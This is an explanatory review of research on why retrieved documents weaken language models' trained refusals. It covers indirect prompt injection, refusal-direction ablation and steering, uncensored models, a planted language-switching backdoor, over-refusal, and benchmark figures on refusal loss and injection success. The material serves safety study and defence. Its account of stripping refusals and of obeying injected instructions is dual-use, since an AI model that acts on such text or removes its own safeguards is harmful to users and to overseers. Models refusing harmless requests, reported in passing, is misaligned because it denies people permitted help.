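# How Retrieved Text Overrides a Language Model's Trained Refusals: What Interpretability Shows

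## Retrieval, refusal and the tools for looking inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, and repeating. Developers train the versions that people chat with to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware, and these models mostly do so when the input is only a question. Many products first search a document collection or the web and paste the results into the input, and with that text in place many models refuse less reliably. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reports this for most of the eleven models tested, even though the added text came from Wikipedia. Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a network as well as its output, have several competing explanations for this.

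### From a query to an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a query and a language model uses them to answer it. Companies like RAG because it reduces invented facts, brings in recent information without retraining, and lets answers include citations.

The standard pipeline has two parts, a retriever and a language model. The user types a query. The retriever searches the collection and returns the top *k* passages, meaning the *k* passages that score highest for relevance. Some retrievers, such as the long-established BM25, score a passage by the words it shares with the query; others turn both into vectors and compare those. A template then joins an instruction, the passages and the query into one text, and the model writes an answer to the whole. An and colleagues write this as

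r = G(i ⊕ D ⊕ q)

where G is the model, i the instruction, D the retrieved passages, q the query and ⊕ the joining done by the template. In their own tests the collection was English Wikipedia, cut into about 20 million paragraphs, and the retriever returned five paragraphs per question.

Without retrieval, the same model computes G(i′ ⊕ q), which is the baseline. Adding retrieval changes the instruction as well as the documents, because a typical RAG instruction includes a line like "You should only use the following documents." If a model refuses less often with retrieval, the cause could be the documents or the instruction to use only them.

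After the template is applied, the model receives one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that it reads and writes. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe this input as a continuous stream that holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the output of tools and the model's own earlier text. Only role tags divide this stream. They are special markers that the provider's software inserts to label each stretch as system, user, assistant or tool, and some models have a further label for their private reasoning. A tag that a user types by hand normally has no effect, because the software breaks it up into ordinary characters.

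The tags are supposed to mark how much authority each source has. System instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's ability to tell these sources apart "role separation". The model has to learn this ability, because nothing in the architecture stops a tool's text from influencing the output the way a user's text does.

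Ye and colleagues recount that the system of tags also developed piecemeal. Around 2020, people who wanted an answer from GPT-3 typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts, because the model had been trained on written dialogue and would continue it. In 2022, ChatGPT replaced these typed labels with fixed markers. The tool tag came later, to return the results of simple function calls, and was then used for everything an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) fetches from outside. In a plain RAG system, the passages may not have their own tag, because a template can paste them into the user's turn beside the question.

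### How training produces refusals

After pretraining, a model can predict text but has no particular tendency to refuse. Refusal comes from a later stage, which *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls "alignment" and lists as a separate step from training.

Developers mostly use two techniques to train models to refuse. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the model's weights until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers to the same request, and training makes the kind they prefer more probable, including refusals when they prefer those to harmful answers. Both techniques shift probabilities rather than installing a rule that the model looks up, and the shift may not carry over to inputs unlike those in training.

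RAG may be such a case. Most safety research has studied models without retrieval, and An and colleagues suspect that an instruction to synthesise information from sources does not match what safety training covered. This is a guess, because they examined the models' answers but not their activations, and they leave identifying the mechanism to others.

Anyone counting trained refusals has to separate them from two other things that look similar. Many products run a separate classifier that can block harmful text before it reaches the user, even when the model itself has complied. A model may also decline because it can't find the answer in the documents. In the same study, Gemma-7B declined 22% of a set of harmless questions that Wikipedia could answer, and part of its apparent safety under RAG came from reading the documents poorly.

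### A harmful question, or a command in the document

Retrieved text can be involved in a failure in two quite different ways.

In one case that An and colleagues observed, a user asked for a misleading speech promoting climate change denial. The retriever found a passage on why people deny climate change and how to answer them. The model reworked this ordinary, even helpful, text into the speech it should have declined to write. In a *harmful question with documents* like this one, the user asks for something harmful and the documents contain no commands.

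Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a recipe page. The page contains a sentence asking AI assistants to write all summaries in rhyme, and the assistant complies. The user's request was harmless. The problem is the *injected instruction*, a command inside retrieved text that neither the user nor the developer authorised. Rhyming does no damage, but an injected instruction could also tell an assistant to send someone's files elsewhere.

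The usual name for this, indirect prompt injection, comes from *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023). Earlier work on hostile prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so an attacker can plant text where a search is likely to find it, without taking part in the victim's conversation. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and they demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat assistant, then powered by GPT-4, and on test applications of their own.

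Researchers sometimes discuss both failures under the heading of RAG safety, but the two may not share a cause. A model would not refuse a request for rhyme in any setting, so weakened refusal can't explain that failure; the model's mistake is following an instruction from the wrong source. A Wikipedia paragraph about climate denial contains no instructions, so the lost refusal is hard to attribute to an instruction in the document. The two failures overlap when an injected instruction asks for something harmful. The model then has two reasons not to comply, the content of the instruction and its source, and researchers who record only whether it complied can't tell which reason failed to stop it.

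### How information moves through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the standard picture of how one works. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

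x ← x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x ← x + feedforward(x)

The running vector is called the *residual stream*. Each token has one, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory that the network's components read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. "Activations" is the general term for these intermediate numbers.

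Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each layer contains many *attention heads*. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, collects information from them in proportion to those weights, and writes the result into the current token's stream. A head's weights always sum to one, so a longer input divides the same total among more tokens. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. Some researchers interpret it as a memory, in which a pattern in the stream calls up associations learned in training.

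A head can read from earlier tokens but not from later ones, a restriction called *causal attention*. If the documents come before the question, as in the formula above, every token of the question can draw on the documents, but the documents' own vectors don't depend on the question. When an agent fetches a web page after the user's request, the order is reversed. The page cannot change the request's vectors, so any loss of refusal must arise at tokens after the request. A change measured on the request's own tokens would point to a mistake in the set-up. Only the last token can draw on the whole input, which is why so many experiments measure there.

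### What the tools can and cannot establish

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) applies most of the tools to a harmless case. It studies Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model with a backdoor planted during pretraining. When a three-word Latin phrase follows an English passage, the model continues in French.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labeled activations to test whether certain information can be read from them. A common score is AUROC, which measures how well the probe separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A good score shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

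A probe's training data determines what it measures. In real conversations, text inside user tags also reads like a question, so a probe for roles could learn the style instead of the tag. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping identical passages of web text in each of five role tags, so only the tag differed. A probe's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English at every layer, and between layers 17 and 26 the probes classified the triggered text as English. Interventions on the network showed that the signal that would go on to produce French was still present in those layers.

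*Activation patching* is one such intervention, and it takes three runs. In the clean run, the researcher records the activations for an input that produces the behaviour, here the Latin phrase followed by French. In the corrupted run, noise replaces the phrase and the output goes back to English. The patched run repeats the corrupted one with a single activation swapped for its clean value, and the result is the share of the lost behaviour that returns:

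recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) × 100%

Each term is the difference between the model's scores for French and English words. Restoring the last layer's feed-forward output alone brought back about 62% of the effect, while no single attention head in the early layers brought back more than about 3%. Patching can show that an activation carries the difference between two particular runs, but not what the activation represents or whether other pairs of inputs would give the same result.

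Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention and hide its effect. For retrieval, the obvious comparison is between runs of the same question with and without documents, but these runs are awkward to compare because the inputs differ in length and their tokens don't line up.

In *ablation*, by contrast, the researcher removes one part of a run in which the behaviour occurs and observes what stops. The researcher can set an activation to zero, replace it with an average or with noise, or remove a single direction *u* (of length one) from the vector *x* by computing x − (x·u)u. Ablation can establish that a behaviour depends on the removed part, but it cannot by itself show whether that part has a specific role in the behaviour or whether removing it damages the model more generally. In Gaperon, corrupting the last token's vector at any layer stopped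 the switch to French, even at layers where the probes had found nothing, but it also impaired the model's other abilities.

*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations instead of removing it. For instance, subtracting a multiple of a "sentiment direction" is enough to reverse the sentiment of generated text. Steering can show that changing the activations in a certain way is enough to change the output, but not that the model normally produces that output the same way, since a strong push may produce activations that no real text would. The refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, is the kind of direction researchers add or remove in such experiments.

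All of these methods require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to avoid this requirement. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, in the hope that each direction will correspond to one recognisable concept. It can suggest candidate features that nobody had thought to label, but this doesn't show that the model uses them in its computation.

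The evidence on that last point is rather discouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four types of autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of their two settings, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance, normally considered a good fit, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. On real models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at or near random values scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

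Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that autoencoders trained on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text have one. If an autoencoder reveals no refusal feature in a RAG prompt, the autoencoder's own training data may be the reason.

### Four explanations

Researchers have used these tools to test four accounts of why refusals fail when retrieved text is present:

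- Relevant documents activate knowledge that the model already holds, and the answer draws on it.
- A long context dilutes the harmful request, so that too little of it reaches the point where refusal would begin.
- The network processes the retrieved text as an instruction, whatever its role tag.
- The network registers that the request is harmful, but something suppresses the refusal that would normally follow.

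## How retrieved text changes refusal rates

The evidence that retrieval weakens refusals comes mainly from two studies published in 2025. One gave models a fixed set of Wikipedia paragraphs with each harmful question, and the other let models run their own searches. Both tested models from roughly 2023 to 2025, so their percentages may not apply to newer models.

### Eleven models and five Wikipedia paragraphs

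An and colleagues collected 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets, covering 16 risk categories such as malware, fraud and misinformation. They assumed that a model should not answer any of these questions, with or without documents. Each of their eleven models then faced every question under three conditions:

- no documents, and an instruction to use only its own knowledge
- the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs, and an instruction to use only those
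- the same five paragraphs, and permission to use its own knowledge as well

Llama Guard 2, a language model trained for the task, then classified the answers as safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers when they had documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, or from about 17 answers to more than 500, and these answers spread from 7 of the 16 categories to all of them.

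Allowing the models to use their own knowledge made almost no difference, so the strict wording of the instruction is unlikely to be the main cause. However, both retrieval conditions still told the models to answer from documents.

Harmful answers in the retrieved Wikipedia text probably don't explain most of the change in refusal rates. An and colleagues had Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B check the retrieved paragraphs for unsafe answers. They counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both models flagged it, and a set of five as unsafe if it contained at least one such paragraph. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. Most of these were about malware, where an article on a famous historical case can partly answer a dangerous question.

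The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from each model, first without documents and then with the two kinds of document set.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
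| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Unsafe documents made an unsafe answer far more likely, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers that came from safe document sets was therefore

(0.947 × 7.9) / (0.947 × 7.9 + 0.053 × 31.5) ≈ 81.8%

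That share depends on the collection and might well be lower for a search over the open web. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence because it directly compares giving the model no documents with giving it safe ones.

Some of the sets labelled safe probably contained harmful answers that the two judges missed. Requiring both judges to agree makes misses more likely, and the researchers' manual corrections removed false alarms rather than adding missed cases. But if truly safe documents had no effect, and missed ones were as harmful as the ones the judges caught, about 24% of the sets labelled safe would have to be wrong to produce 7.9%, which seems like too many for Wikipedia paragraphs.

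### How a safe document leads to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that the model gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In some, the model repurposed what the documents contained. For example, it used a passage on how police follow fleeing cars with GPS trackers in an answer about evading the police. In others, the model added knowledge of its own that it would not have given without retrieval, even though the instruction told it to use only the documents.

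A general habit of ignoring the documents doesn't reliably predict this second behaviour, where a model adds harmful knowledge. The researchers measured that habit on harmless questions by replacing the relevant paragraphs with five random ones, so a model that relied entirely on its documents would get every answer wrong. Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, so it clearly used its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, yet safe documents still weakened its refusals. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored similarly on this test, at 2.9% and 1.9%, but their rates of unsafe answers with safe documents were 11.4% and 0.7%.

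A single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably, and adding more tended to increase the number of unsafe answers. Most of the paragraphs were short, with a minimum of 1,000 characters, so even five of them are a small input for the models tested.

### How far to trust the automated judge

Llama Guard 2 agreed with a second automated judge, from the safety benchmark HarmBench, on 85% of answers. An and colleagues take this as a sign of good accuracy, but the 15% disagreement is larger than the whole effect for Llama-3-8B. Using the same judge in every condition helps only if it makes the same mistakes in each. The judge may raise more false alarms when the model is given documents, because a summary of Wikipedia material on a dangerous subject is harder to recognise as safe than a flat refusal.

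Some of the categories, such as unauthorised legal advice and tailored financial advice, are also debatable. The researchers acknowledge that a system built to search legal statutes may be right to answer legal questions.

The table could also understate the loss of refusals. The judge checked whether answers were unsafe, not whether the model refused, so it would count a vague but harmless reply as safe even if the model had stopped refusing. I trust the direction of the result for models like Llama-3-8B more than the exact percentages.

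### Agents that run their own searches

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025; listed by NeurIPS as *Information Retrieval Induced Safety Degradation in AI Agents*) measured refusals directly, and in a more realistic setting. It compared each of five small or inexpensive models, without retrieval, to three agents built on the same model. One agent could search Wikipedia, and the other two, built with the software frameworks Agno and AutoGen, could search the open web. The agents decided whether to search and what to search for.

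For the four open models, the researchers also tested public "uncensored" versions, whose makers had removed internal refusal directions from the weights. These versions ran without retrieval and show roughly how a model behaves when someone disables refusal on purpose.

The table shows the percentage of requests that each system refused on SafeArena, a benchmark of 250 harmful tasks for web agents. The margins of error are mostly between 6 and 12 points.

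| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web (Agno) | Web (AutoGen) | Uncensored, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 72 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 61 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 57 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86 | 57 | 57 | 47 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | 63 | not tested |

Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate fell from 84% to 63% with Wikipedia, and to 61% and 60% with the two web agents. On 200 unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, it fell from 97% to 80% with Wikipedia, and to 78% and 83% with the web agents. Nearly all of the drop on these harmful requests appeared with Wikipedia alone, although the abstract describes a consistent decline as access broadens.

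The abstract also claims that agents built on safety-trained models often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval. Some results on the paper's two bias benchmarks support this. On harmful requests, however, the uncensored version refused least in every comparison in the main results, often by a wide margin. An additional test did support the claim. When Llama-3.2-3B used a vector-based retriever, it refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, while its uncensored version refused 54%.

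Retrieval also made larger models refuse less often, but the drop was smaller. On SafeArena, access to Wikipedia lowered the refusal rate of Gemma's 1-billion-parameter version from 82% to 24%, and that of its 27-billion-parameter version from 91% to 70%. Adding safety reminders to the agents' instructions had uneven results. The reminders raised Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate with Wikipedia from 63% to 79%, but the rate for Mistral's Agno web agent barely changed, going from 57% to 55%.

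### Does the content of the documents matter?

Yu and colleagues conclude that the degradation is "largely independent of retrieved context itself", based on a comparison of three Wikipedia agents built on Llama-3.2-3B. The first ran a single search and read one document. The second ran up to four rounds of searching with ten documents each. The third did the same with better search terms, which raised its score on a separate retrieval test from 17% to 50%. Most of the loss of refusals appeared with the single document. Reading more documents increased the loss only slightly, and better searching did not increase it further.

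This is good evidence that the amount of text and the quality of the search matter little for that model, but much weaker evidence that the content doesn't matter. All three agents searched for material related to the request, and none received random pages or an empty result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having documents from the effect of those documents being relevant.

The agent's instructions are another possible cause. The researchers suggest that retrieved content may change the task from judging a request to synthesising information, or that instructions to retrieve and answer may outweigh safety instructions. Testing an agent with the usual instructions and a search tool that returned nothing would have helped to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the retrieved content.

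The two studies' results also differ somewhat on the effect of adding more documents, which An and colleagues found kept raising the rate of unsafe answers. The studies used different models, measures and instructions, so it's hard to know which difference is responsible. In both studies, one document was enough to start the effect. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, likewise found that search agents were more likely than their base models to produce harmful output, and that fine-tuning the agents purely for usefulness increased the risk.

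### Harmful questions on newer models

Outside researchers can't always test commercial models on harmful questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) left commercial models out of *RAG-Safety-Bench* because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) included three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, though these are behind the current frontier. The researchers gave each model a harmful request and the address of a relevant page, and recorded whether it fetched the page. The models did so for 21 to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93 to 99% when asked only to summarise the same page. The harmful requests evidently made them less likely to fetch the page, but a model that fetches it may still refuse to give a harmful answer.

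The study also scored the answers of seven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. When a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time on average. This rate does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because the models had already shown some willingness by fetching the page, and the researchers had deliberately chosen pages that supported the harmful request. A written refusal was not reliable evidence that a model hadn't fetched the page, since about a third of the harmful fetches came with one.

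### Injected instructions on newer models

Developers' system cards, the reports that accompany new models, include figures on how often the models follow injected instructions. A low rate doesn't mean that a model would refuse a harmful question when ordinary documents are in its context.

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, rising to 63% with 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, TechFeed gives success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, on a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 results can't safely be compared directly because the tests and numbers of attempts differ. The improvement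 from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is easier to trust, since Opus 4.8 was tested on the same newer benchmark and had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%.

How often attacks succeed depends a lot on where they take place and on the software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that added safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 in a browser to 0.5%. VentureBeat also reports that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment succeeded, while a single attempt in a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 test scenarios. When a low rate is due to outside safeguards, we can learn little from it about what happens inside the model.

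OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. All of these results come from the developers' own reports. An independent test, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), suggests that strong resistance to injected instructions doesn't prevent every other kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions that contained untrusted instructions, but it caused harm in 26% of sessions with no attacker. Across five models, when the cause of harm was known, it was usually that the task itself asked for the harmful step or that the agent never saw the hazard.

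### What an explanation has to fit

A single ordinary paragraph of retrieved text makes some models less likely to refuse harmful questions, so hidden commands and harmful answers in the text can't fully explain the effect.

The effect of retrieved text also differs greatly between models. Without documents, Llama-2-7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. With safe documents, the rate rose to 7.8% for Llama-2-7B but only to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An and colleagues found that even with identical documents, models became less safe in different categories. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also found that relevant documents without the harmful answer affected some models much more than others. Safe documents hardly affected Zephyr, a version of Mistral with its safety training removed, as one would expect if retrieval mainly interferes with refusals and Zephyr rarely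 refuses anyway.

Retrieved text can also cause unnecessary refusals, some of which have nothing to do with safety. When An and colleagues asked harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, Llama-3-70B declined to answer 4.7% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 4.5%, both far less often than Gemma-7B. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a safety-related kind, in which models refuse a harmless question because some of the retrieved documents are harmful. Retrieved documents can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it.

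## How refusal is represented inside a model

To study how documents affect a model's refusals, researchers need a way to measure refusal inside the network. Most use the refusal direction, following *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on thirteen chat models. Later studies suggest that a single direction is too simple a picture, which affects how to interpret measurements taken with documents in the context.

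### Deriving the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that the chat template adds between the instruction and the answer. For each layer and each of these positions, the researchers computed two averages and subtracted one from the other:

μ = mean activation on the harmful instructions

ν = mean activation on the harmless instructions

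r = μ − ν

Averaging removes most of what varies from one instruction to the next and keeps what differs between the two groups. This gives one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose among the candidates. They picked the one that most affected refusal when they added or removed it and changed the model's other behaviour least.

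Dividing r by its length |r| gives a vector r̂ of length one. For any activation x, three operations follow:

projection: p = x·r̂

addition: x′ = x + r

ablation: x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂

The projection is a single number that measures how far x extends along the direction. Arditi and colleagues added r only at the layer it came from, but they ablated it at every layer. They applied both interventions at all token positions.

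A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of several thousand. Two harmful prompts give (4, 1, 5) and (6, 3, 3), with an average of (5, 2, 4). Two harmless prompts give (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, −1), with an average of (2, 2, 0). Then

r = (5, 2, 4) − (2, 2, 0) = (3, 0, 4)

|r| = √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5

r̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8)

The harmful average has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the harmless average has one of 1.2. A new request with activation (5, 1, 5) has a projection of 7, so it looks like the harmful group. Ablation turns it into

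(5, 1, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8, 1, −0.6)

which has a projection of zero. Zero is lower than the harmless average of 1.2, so ablation doesn't put the model into the state that an ordinary harmless prompt would produce. Addition is easier to interpret in this respect: adding r to the harmless average gives exactly the harmful average.

Many papers report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of x. Retrieval might change one measure without changing the other. The request above has a cosine of 7/√51, or about 0.98. If documents changed its activation to (5, 10, 5), the projection would still be 7, but the cosine would fall to 7/√150, or about 0.57, because the vector would be longer in another direction. That extra length may affect refusal, because transformers rescale the vector before each block, which makes the same refusal component a smaller share of the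 input to later layers. An experiment on retrieval should therefore report both the projection and the cosine.

### The evidence for a single direction

The thirteen models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested ablation on 100 harmful instructions. They gave each answer two scores, one based on whether it contained stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and the other on whether Llama Guard 2 classified it as unsafe.

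Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions. Ablating the direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Together, the two interventions support the claim that this direction can control refusal in these models. The researchers describe their work as an existence proof and say their method of extracting the direction probably isn't the best one. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. All thirteen models they tested are now old.

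In another test on one small model, text that stopped the model from refusing also lowered the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless prompts, while random text of the same length did not. Retrieval experiments also need irrelevant text of equal length as a control.

The ablation result doesn't show where in the network refusal arises. Removing the direction everywhere would stop refusal whether the network computes refusal once and carries it forward or several layers contribute to it, with later layers making up for a loss earlier on. Removing the direction from one layer at a time would be a better test of redundancy, but if the model still refused, the researcher could have picked an unimportant layer. If refusal is redundant, retrieved text may lower the projection onto the direction at one layer without affecting the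 answer.

### Danger, wording or refusal

The original study used harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. The two groups differ in danger, topic, vocabulary and whether the models refused them, so a difference of means can reflect all four. The yoga answer suggests that adding the direction made the model treat the subject as dangerous, rather than simply making it decline, but this is only one example.

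Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They sorted prompts by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them, then computed directions from different pairs of groups. The usual direction is the difference between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. They computed a second direction from harmless prompts the model wrongly refused and harmless prompts it answered. If both directions captured refusal itself, they should be similar, but their cosine similarity averaged about 0.10, meaning they were nearly perpendicular.

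This result counts somewhat against the view that the usual direction tracks alarming words. Models often refuse harmless prompts because the prompts sound dangerous, and if that view were right, those prompts should have shifted activations the same way as harmful ones. However, the second direction was less stable, and the researchers had only a few dozen wrongly refused prompts for a separate test.

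Joad and colleagues held harmfulness constant by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the usual refusal direction. Projection onto the usual direction therefore probably mixes the harmfulness of a request with the decision to refuse it, and some researchers argue that models encode the two separately.

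### Different directions for different refusals

Joad and colleagues also asked whether a model uses the same direction for every kind of refusal. They built eleven categories of refusal from four benchmarks. Seven mostly concern content, such as hate speech, help with crimes and professional advice that a chatbot isn't qualified to give. The other four cover requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. For each category, they computed a direction from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

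On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, so they were nearly the same. The general safety direction had a cosine of only 0.30 with the one for unsupported requests and 0.13 with the one for incomplete requests. Sampling error can't explain these gaps, because directions computed from separate samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99.

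A cosine of 0.30 is still well above chance. Gemma's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But part of the similarity may come from the method. Ten of the eleven categories used harmless prompts from the same pool, and subtracting nearly the same average from different groups makes the resulting directions look more alike.

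Adding any of the directions usually had a similar effect. The researchers used 200 test prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each. With strong steering, Gemma refused at least 92% of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, whichever direction they added. The directions differed more at a moderate strength, where the seven content-related ones made Gemma refuse 96 to 100% of the harmless prompts, compared with 47 to 71% for the other four. But the weaker directions mainly needed to be added at a higher strength. The hate speech direction produced refusals of 98% of harmful and 65% of harmless prompts, and the direction for indeterminate requests produced similar rates, 98% and 71%, at twice the strength.

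The choice of direction also changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limits as an AI. With most of the content-related directions, the refusals were mainly about safety or ethics. The pattern was less consistent on Llama-3-8B, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person led to safety-related refusals more often than any other kind.

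Ablation showed larger differences than steering did. Gemma refused all of the test prompts before the researchers removed a direction derived from safety prompts. Afterward, it still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in each of the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in any of the seven content-related ones. Additional directions may also help explain why the uncensored models in Yu and colleagues' agent tests still refused some harmful tasks.

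A refusal direction's influence on refusal can depend heavily on how the prompts used to find it were selected. In the study, the researchers derived two directions for Gemma from the same safety dataset, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts for each but selecting them differently. Removing one direction ended 1.8% of the model's refusals, and removing the other ended 75.8%. Llama and Qwen also showed large gaps. Two research groups could therefore measure the refusal direction under retrieval and reach opposite conclusions because one group's direction had almost no influence on refusal.

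Joad and colleagues argue that the different directions share a common core. In their summary, they report that a direction built from all eleven categories works broadly, with figures of 70 to 87%. In their detailed results, however, they attribute those figures to directions made in other ways and give averages of 35 to 46% for the mixed one. They also looked for a core with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, whose activity best separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Almost 900 features appeared on all eleven lists. But only a small share of features is normally active at any one token, so with lists this long, many of the shared features may hardly distinguish the two groups. I put more weight on the steering results, which suggest that the directions converge on something common.

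### "I won't help" and "I don't know"

If a RAG model uses the same direction to refuse harmful requests and to decline when the documents lack the answer, a change in the projection onto it could come from either kind of refusal.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare two similar kinds of refusal in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In one set, all four questions ask how to find a phone number. The first is about a character in an invented novel, whose number nobody can know. The second is about a named woman in the user's apartment building, which is a privacy problem. The other two are harmless controls about the Library of Congress and the building's management office.

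The researchers subtracted the activations for each control from those for its matching refusal, then averaged the differences to get a knowledge direction and a safety direction. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and a version of each with extra training on both kinds of refusal. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. It was 0.78 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 for Gemma-3-12B, two newer models.

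Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, out of a total of 1, and they take this to mean that the shared component is dominant. But the number follows from the cosine alone. If two directions of length one have a cosine c, the projection of each onto the line halfway between them is

√((1 + c)/2)

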